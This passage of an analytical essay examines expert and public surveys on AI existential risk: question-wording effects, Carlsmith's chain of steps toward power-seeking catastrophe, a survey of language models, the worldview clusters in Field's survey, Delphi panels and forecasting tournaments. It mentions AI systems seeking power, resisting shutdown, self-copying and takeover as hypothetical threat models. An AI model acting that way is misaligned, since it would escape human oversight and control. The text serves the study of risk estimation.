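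The published dates also depend on the analysts' choices. Each researcher supplies only three points, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must use judgement both to fit a curve to those points and to merge hundreds of curves into one.

A larger gap appeared when AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but they did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. In all three surveys, the gap was more than 60 years.

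Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differed. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about jobs came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may remind people how hard full automation would be. In the paper's preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that researchers may have thought of physical work only when they read about jobs, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, though they were instructed to ignore adoption in both questions.

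The surveys also asked about catastrophe in several ways. In 2023, every participant was assigned the first question in the table and one of the other three, chosen at random.

| Question in the 2023 survey | Answers | Median | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect of machines that can do every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
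| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Chance that AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the third question should have a lower answer than the second. Instead, its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the second, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025) reports the same pattern for 2022. The medians exaggerate the difference because researchers tend to give round numbers. The share who answered 10% or more was only 4 percentage points higher for the third question, which could be chance, but that was enough to double the median. Mentioning a specific danger may also have raised the answers by bringing it to mind.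 The 100-year limit lowered the answers, as it should.

The researchers' answers about extinction were stable compared with the public's, which shifted from 2% to 1 in 30 million. But AI Impacts asked for percentages in all four questions and varied the description of the catastrophe, while Karger and colleagues varied the answer format. By September 2024, Karger's team had not tried the "1 in X" format on experts or superforecasters.

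Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that it would make much difference. She argues in the *FAQ* that a researcher whose real estimate is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and would have no reason to write 5%. Khan's 15% suggests that people don't always round this way. Grace's better argument is that the median would still be 5% even if every answer of 0% or 1% stood for a tiny chance. It could collapse as the public's did only if researchers who wrote 5% also meant "practically nil".

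She also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of superhuman AI give somewhat higher estimates than those who have not, with medians of 9% and 5% on the extinction questions. If asking for percentages inflated the answers of people unused to small probabilities, she would expect the opposite. This is weaker evidence, because people worried about AI have more reason to think about it.

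Grace and colleagues treat the effects of wording as evidence against the accuracy of their own results. They write that if a seemingly unimportant change to a question moves the forecast by decades, even the average answer to any one version is a poor guide. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but it had not published the results when the *FAQ* appeared.

### Adding up routes and multiplying steps

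Splitting an event into parts, which psychologists call unpacking, can also change its stated probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked people how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had various causes. The average answers were 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. Other people, who judged "natural causes" as a single category, gave an average of 58%. Unpacking raises the total because a general label doesn't bring every case to mind.

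A survey that asked separately about engineered diseases, automated warfare and loss of control would therefore probably find a higher total risk from AI than one that asked about "AI catastrophe". The difference alone would not show which total was more accurate. Unpacking the risk in this way reminds people of dangers they had forgotten, but it also encourages them to give a few per cent to each item, however many are listed.

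Whether the parts are alternative routes to a disaster or steps on the way to it makes a large difference to the arithmetic. If a catastrophe requires six steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, then

chance of catastrophe = 0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

If there are instead six independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, then

chance of catastrophe = 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

People who estimate by feel are likely to overestimate the probability in the first case and underestimate it in the second, as Bar-Hillel's participants did when they bet on drawing marbles. The first description may therefore leave people far more worried than the second, although the risk is the same.

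Carlsmith's calculation is the best known of the first kind. He estimated a probability of about 5% that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability in the table is conditional on everything above it having happened.

| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes and carries out plans | 65% | 65% |
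| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in such ways, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

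Small changes to the probability of each step have a large effect on the result. Lowering every probability by 10 percentage points would give 1.6%, and raising every probability by 10 points, with the last one at 100%, would give about 13%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

Yudkowsky thinks that calculations of this kind tend to give probabilities that are far too low, and calls the error the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a forecast from August 2015 by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination, which does not by itself show that the forecast was unsound. Yudkowsky objects to the method because a candidate who has survived three stages has shown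 that he is stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance at the fourth should be well above 50%.

The same mistake could affect estimates about AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is inherently hard to control. If it is, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 95% chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 65% chance. Each step considered alone then has an 80% chance, and someone who multiplies these figures gets 26%. The true chance of all six is the average of 0.95⁶ and 0.65⁶, which is about 41%. The first figure is too low because each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control, which raises the probability of the next step.

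Yudkowsky also says that people are reluctant to assign any step a probability close to 100%, so a forecaster can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough steps. He adds that people forget the outcome could happen without some of the steps.

Carlsmith's estimate avoids some of this. He estimated the chance of each step given the earlier ones. This is the correct procedure, but he could still have misjudged how much the earlier steps should change his mind. He was willing to put the last step at 95%. His total covers one kind of catastrophe before 2070, so other kinds and later dates would add to it. A reader who thinks he missed a route can estimate that route separately.

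The calculation also shows where people disagree. Someone who accepts every estimate except the third, which she puts at 90% instead of 40%, gets a total of about 12%. She and Carlsmith can then argue about how hard it is to build safe systems, which is more productive than arguing about whether the total is 5% or 12%. People tend to overestimate the probability of a chain of events when they judge it as a whole, so a low product may sometimes correct their intuition.

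The multiple-stage fallacy can also lead forecasters to overestimate the chance of doom. Soares argues that humanity must get many things right to avoid disaster, which makes survival the result of a chain of steps. A forecaster who is reluctant to put any of those steps near 100%, or who forgets that success at one makes success at the next more likely, will underestimate the chance of survival. Anyone who applies Yudkowsky's objection to Carlsmith's list should also apply it to Soares's argument.

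### One survey question put to 241 language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the second question in the AI Impacts table. On 6 November 2026, he asked each model five times at every available reasoning setting, from no reasoning to the maximum. Each answer included a probability, a 90% confidence range, the most likely cause and a short explanation.

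The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The AI researchers who had answered the same question had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 0% and 70%. Loss of control over AI was given as the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers.

The models' close agreement is much weaker evidence about the risk than the same agreement among 241 independent experts would be, because the models learned from much of the same human writing. That writing probably includes published surveys of experts, and perhaps this question and its results. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and the models may have relied on such sources for their other answers without mentioning them. Developers also train models to answer sensitive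 questions in particular ways. Asking another hundred models would measure the models' typical answer more precisely but add little evidence about the risk itself.

Kauk considers whether models' estimates might reflect information about their own abilities that people lack. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This could be because capable models are better at detecting how dangerous AI could become, but a simpler explanation is that expensive models are trained differently. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models, but no higher. Kauk suggests separating these explanations by testing whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

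The models' 10% may also depend on how the question was asked. Kauk used a single English prompt to ask for a probability between 0 and 1, and gave no examples of rare events. He did not ask for a "1 in X" chance, so we don't know whether the models' answers would fall as far as the public's did.

If someone has read the surveys of AI researchers and then raises her estimate because a chatbot also gives a figure of 10%, she is probably counting the same researchers' opinions twice.

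## Surveys of experts and the two opposed views of AI

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe cover almost the whole scale. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99%, and Yann LeCun has put it below 1%. Most experts could hold views in between, and those at the extremes could have reasoned their way there, so this range alone doesn't show that experts have split into two camps or that they think in black and white.

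### Field's survey of 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines which beliefs lie behind the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About two thirds of the 111 who replied were academics. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows how many agreed with each statement and the average rating in each profession. "AGI" here means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

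| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare of their own that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
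| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

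Some answers tended to go together. People who expected AIs to remain tools were more likely to think that the risks are overstated, that we can always turn AIs off, and that someone should build AGI soon. People who expected AIs to have drives for self-preservation were more likely to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls these clusters "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent", and concludes that experts hold two distinct worldviews.

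Participants also rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. Those who knew the safety terms tended to worry more. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Another of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself. According to Field's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. In Field's table, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the other 37% knew at least a little about it. More experts knew of the idea than the abstract suggests, though most could not have explained it.

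Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than from disagreement with it. This is possible, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Some of the correlations were also weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so either answer accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The most worried participants knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that worry comes from unfamiliarity with how AI systems work.

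An experiment within the survey roughly tested whether information changes minds. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. The texts were Stuart Russell's summary of the case for concern, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, for comparison, a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing, and worry rose slightly overall, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

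Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Reading a short passage is also a poor substitute for knowing a field's literature.

### Whether experts come in two types

Correlated answers do not show that there are two types of expert. Taller people tend to weigh more, but people don't divide into a tall, heavy type and a short, light type. Field drew a link between two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25. At 0.25, one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. No analysis in the study sorted the participants themselves into groups.

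The standard deviation, which measures the spread of the answers, gives a better idea of how divided the experts were. It would have been 2 if half had strongly agreed with a statement and half had strongly disagreed, and 1.41 if they had spread evenly over the five answers. It was between 1.03 and 1.32 for all nine statements, so the experts were less concentrated at the two extremes than if they had picked answers at random. Two milder camps, one answering "agree" and the other "disagree", could still produce similar figures.

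Many experts held beliefs from both clusters. 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have thought both. The two beliefs are compatible, because someone who thinks a 5% risk is worth studying may also think that people who say 50% are exaggerating.

Safety researchers stand out in the table, but there were very few of them. All nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that about seven people answered. Most of them had taken part in the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the study. Fellows of one programme are likely to have read the same arguments, so their agreement is weak evidence about safety researchers in general. Even these researchers were only slightly more likely than other experts to expect drives for self-preservation, although that expectation is supposed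 to be a core belief of the "agent" camp.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists into types. They used latent profile analysis, which groups people by the pattern of their answers, in this case about risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9% of the scientists, was "ambivalent", meaning that they saw high risks and high benefits. Another 28.8% were "ambiguous", 20.6% positive, 9.5% sceptical and 0.2% indifferent. Among the public, only 21.2% were ambivalent. The method can divide a continuous range of opinion into groups, so there are not necessarily five distinct types. Even so, dividing the scientists into enthusiasts and alarmists would misdescribe the largest group.

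### What AI researchers worry about most

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by careless or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). A separate category for keeping AI under human control and in line with human values accounted for 4%.

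O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and policy. It shows that few researchers consider extinction the main problem, but not that the other 97% dismiss the danger, because everyone had to name a single worry. Such a question makes experts seem indifferent to everything else, just as a question about extinction alone makes them seem preoccupied with it. A researcher could give the typical estimate in the AI Impacts surveys, a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome, and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

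The researchers were generally hopeful, and 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier survey. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers nevertheless favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That figure combines people who would halt the work with people who would merely like more time.

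Some researchers fit neither of Field's clusters, since they evidently expect very powerful AI and look forward to it. In what appears to be the London survey, those who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks, according to Tech Brew (2025). In Field's sample, by contrast, the people who wanted AGI soon tended to expect AI to remain a tool.

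### A panel of 272 experts on 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI that pursues its own goals. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

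The experts estimated that, if organisations carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%, followed by cyberattacks and weapons, at 21.0%. They estimated that practical, affordable precautions by governments and companies would lower both figures to about 12% and leave only five risks above 10%.

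These estimates cover more than existential risk. A catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost in 2005. The experts could also count damage to privacy or democracy. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments, which used a threshold of 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030.

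The Delphi method is meant to separate real disagreement from misunderstanding, since people who misread a question can correct themselves after seeing other answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Saeri and colleagues report the pooled judgements but not how much they changed between rounds, so we cannot tell whether seeing other answers brought the experts closer to agreement. The survey form also filled in each person's previous answers, which made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

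Afterwards, the experts still disagreed most about the worst outcomes. They broadly agreed that the typical harm would be substantial, but differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, particularly for risks without precedent, such as AI acting against human goals. The comments that the experts saw about this risk resemble Field's clusters. Some commenters thought it unlikely but potentially very sudden, while others thought it implausible because current AI has no goals of its own.

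The experts also rated how vulnerable various groups are to each risk, from 1 to 5. They met the study's standard for consensus 81% of the time when the median rating was 5, but only 14% of the time when it was 3. Part of this difference, which could look like black-and-white thinking, follows from how medians work. The median can be 5 only if at least half of the experts choose 5, whereas it can be 3 whether they all choose 3 or are spread across the whole scale.

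Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Of the 826 people they invited directly or on a colleague's recommendation, 163 took part, so roughly 40% of the panel must have come through a public sign-up form or professional networks. The experts also rated risks only in their own specialities, and people often choose a speciality because it worries them. Only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%.

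When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, no more than 27% chose any single risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by the concentration of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities. These concerns include present and future harms, and both technical and political failures.

### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

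People who study AI's dangers have divided into two research communities. AI safety researchers work mainly on keeping powerful systems under control, while AI ethics researchers work mainly on fairness, accountability and harm to people now. Some ethics researchers think that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Some engineers reply that a call for "justice" is hard to turn into a change to a program.

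*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) reports that safety researchers and ethics researchers mostly write papers within their own group. Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They labelled each paper by its keywords, and each author by their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people with the same label. Judging by the number of collaborations on each side, the figure would have been about 51% if authors had chosen coauthors without regard to label.

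The divide is probably narrower than that figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of these authors as "mixed" because they had used keywords from both fields. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. In a network with only those two groups, these figures imply an overall share of exactly 83.1%, the share they report. The calculation seems to have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side, much as people with the binary bias do with middling evidence.

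The labelling method also makes co-authors more likely to share a label, because a safety paper they write together counts towards both their labels. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but shuffling cannot correct for this effect, because the shuffled labels no longer depend on which papers each author wrote.

Roytburg and Miller stress that the safety and ethics communities depend on a few well-connected authors to link them. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two communities. But the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network as a whole. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were within five co-author links of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling,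 which is better evidence of separation.

None of these figures measures what researchers believe. Heart surgeons and dermatologists seldom write papers together, but that doesn't mean they disagree about medicine. Researchers in both communities may accept that AI poses both immediate and long-term dangers, as ordinary readers did in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, but work on different ones.

### A catastrophe that builds up slowly

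In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh disputes the assumption, common among safety and ethics researchers, that extinction and everyday harm are separate subjects. The usual picture of existential catastrophe is one overwhelming event in which a superintelligent system wipes out humanity or takes control. The philosopher Toby Ord likewise defines existential catastrophe as the decisive moment at which humanity failed.

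Kasirzadeh adds an accumulative kind of existential risk, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. Disinformation may erode trust, automation may destabilise the economy, and insecure systems may expose power grids to attack. Society could survive each of these alone, but together they could leave it too fragile to recover from a shock it would once have withstood. People usually class these harms as ethical issues. One of Field's respondents similarly said the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow structural harms.

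On this view, a survey that asks experts to choose between existential risk and misinformation offers a false choice, because some may fear that one will lead to the other. The probabilities experts give may also depend on the kind of catastrophe they picture. An expert who takes "extinction" to mean a robot uprising may give a very low figure, even though she thinks there is a fair chance of slow and permanent decline.

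The argument shows that such a catastrophe is possible, but not that it is likely. Societies repair damage, so harms add up only if they arrive faster than people can deal with them. Showing that today's harms are heading for a threshold would require some idea of where the threshold is.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a different pair of opposed views, that AI will bring utopia and that it will bring doom. Both views assume that superintelligence will soon transform the world. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed the world greatly, but over decades and under human control.

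Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that a new method affects the economy only after several slower steps. Companies have to build products from it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around them. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. These delays would give people time to notice and correct problems. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour policies that make society more resilient over drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence.

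Scott Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that people have adopted AI much faster than earlier technologies. They also expect AI to speed up AI research, and AI companies can use their own systems for this without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise.

Many people inside the industry share this expectation. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They report that many leading researchers expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technological revolution did, because they think it will automate AI research and so improve itself. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the most advanced AI companies signed *Pacing the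 Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that progress will accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control AI. The signatories were self-selected, so their number does not show what share of their colleagues agree.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. In a joint article in late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. Much of their dispute is about whether and when such an AGI will be built. Lying between two extremes does not make a moderate position such as Narayanan and Kapoor's more likely to be right. If AI can soon do most AI research, forecasts based on how slowly factories adopted electric motors may badly underestimate how fast AI will improve.

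### When a sharp split is reasonable

A disagreement about one or two premises can be enough to push careful people far apart. Suppose two experts agree that the chance of catastrophe is 50% if two things are both true, and 1% otherwise. One is that AI will soon automate AI research, and the other is that very capable AI will pursue goals of its own. Then

chance of catastrophe = *q* × 50% + (1 − *q*) × 1%

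where *q* is the chance that both premises are true. Treating the premises as independent, an expert who gives each a 90% chance has a *q* of 81% and a p(doom) of about 41%. An expert who gives each a 20% chance has a *q* of 4% and a p(doom) of about 3%.

The first expert would also doubt that we can always turn AIs off and would want more safety research, while the second would consider both concerns overblown. A survey of many such people would find clusters of correlated answers like Field's, even if they had all reasoned carefully and none of them cared which camp they belonged to.

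This explains large differences better than it explains two separate camps. If experts' confidence in the premises varied smoothly from low to high, so would their p(doom). Careful reasoning would leave almost nobody in the middle only if nearly everyone were close to certain that the premises are true or close to certain that they are false. The evidence about future AI hardly justifies that much certainty.

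Binary thinking could produce two opposed camps from much milder disagreement. Suppose one expert gives each premise a 60% chance of being true and another gives each a 40% chance. Their p(doom) should be about 19% and 9%. But if both treat premises they think more likely than not as true, and those they think less likely than not as false, they will say 50% and 1%.

People also have to make either-or choices even when their beliefs are a matter of degree. A researcher who thinks controlling AI is slightly more urgent than making it fair may spend her career in AI safety, while a friend who thinks the reverse may go into AI ethics. They could publish at different conferences and never write a paper together, even though they agree about almost everything.

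Researchers could test whether experts round off their beliefs by asking each of them how likely the premises are, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the premises were true or false. They could then calculate the p(doom) implied by those answers and compare it with the one the expert states. If the stated figures were consistently closer to 0% or 100% than the calculated ones, binary thinking would be a likely cause, among both worried and unworried experts.

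## Forecasts tested by debate and by events

A survey records what experts believe on one day, but not whether they would still believe it after hearing the other side's best arguments or whether their predictions tend to come true. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has had people with opposing views of AI argue for weeks or months and write down their forecasts. Some of those forecasts were about events up to 2025, so researchers have already been able to check them.

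### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts along the way and win money for accuracy and good explanations.

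The table shows median forecasts about AI from a post by the Institute and Rose Hadshar. Extinction here includes a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

| Event caused by AI | 88 superforecasters | About 30 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
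| Human extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but their estimate for 2100 is only 8 times as high. Part of the dispute seems to be about when AI might become so dangerous, rather than whether it ever will. Both groups also gave AI the largest share when the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among existential risks.

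Four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap, even among the most active participants. Karger and colleagues find this less puzzling if people looked mainly for evidence that they were already right, knowing that no result would embarrass them for decades, than if they carefully weighed faint clues about a distant future. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones. These participants also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk, which resembles the false consensus effect.

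Extreme long-range forecasts don't have to come from bias, though. Someone who thinks AI will be harmless until 2030 and very dangerous by 2080 will agree with sceptics about the next few years and disagree with them about the century as a whole.

Participants offered more ordinary explanations in comments on the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One said they had often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the subject by then. Others blamed written exchanges between mostly anonymous teammates, or thought strong team identities had made people stubborn. Commenters also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a leading threat. The experts' median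 may therefore be a poor guide to what AI researchers generally think.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. Some of the disagreement may be about how fragile civilisation is, and arguments about AI would do little to settle that.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the Institute asked participants to predict what the experts and the superforecasters would say, as well as give their own forecasts, and scored those predictions. Researchers call skill at this "intersubjective accuracy" and the practice of rewarding it "reciprocal scoring". Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommended reciprocal scoring for questions that are hard to score in the ordinary way. The hope is that people who understand how the well-informed reason about a question will also reason well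 about it.

The participants who were best at this gave lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters, the median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088% for the best fifth, compared with 0.38% for the whole group. Among AI experts, it was 0.24% for the best fifth, compared with 3% for the whole group. The same pattern appeared for the other threats in the tournament.

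There are several reasons for caution. The best fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may know each other's views without knowing more about AI.

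Projection could produce much of the pattern by itself. Suppose the median superforecaster gives 0.4%, and everyone's guess at that figure is pulled towards their own view, so that it equals

guess = √(own estimate × true median)

Someone whose own estimate is 0.4% guesses correctly, while someone whose own estimate is 10% guesses 2%, five times too high. The second person scores badly because her view is unusual, whether or not it is right. This could explain why the best-scoring experts gave figures close to those of superforecasters. It doesn't explain why the best-scoring superforecasters gave figures well below their own group's median, since projection would favour people near the median.

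There is some evidence that people with high intersubjective accuracy also make better short-range forecasts. The method is too new for anyone to have checked whether they make better forecasts about the year 2100.

### What concerned and sceptical forecasters disagree about

Some readers suspected that the tournament changed few minds because the participants had not understood the arguments. In April and May 2023 the Institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation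 that funded the project, suggested some of the concerned participants.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours. Participants argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Fifteen of the 22 participants changed their forecasts, not counting a sceptic who corrected a typing error. Nine of the fifteen were sceptics, and four of those became less worried. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. They would probably have noticed that change without the debate.

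Another lowered her estimate because she had come to think an AI takeover more likely to leave humanity alive. The project counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a permanent loss of control did not count by itself. A forecaster could therefore lower her estimate without becoming less worried about AI.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. Different expectations about the next few years also explain little of it. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, usually known by 2030, would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg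 and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

A single crux can't be expected to do much because a consistent forecaster has already allowed for both answers. Her present estimate must satisfy

present estimate = *c* × estimate if yes + (1 − *c*) × estimate if no

where *c* is the chance she gives to a "yes". In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned participant at 25% thinks a reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. She would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not, and 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is 25%. Most of the time, by her own reckoning, the answer will make her slightly more worried.

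The two groups also wanted different evidence. Concerned participants cared most about progress in making AI follow human intentions, while sceptics looked for an AI that had actually sought power, or for new technologies that could kill on a large scale. Both groups would also give strong weight to whether people they respected had changed their minds by 2030.

The two groups differed more about the longer term. Both thought that AI would very probably surpass humans in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues don't fully explain why sceptics expected such a long delay between these two developments.

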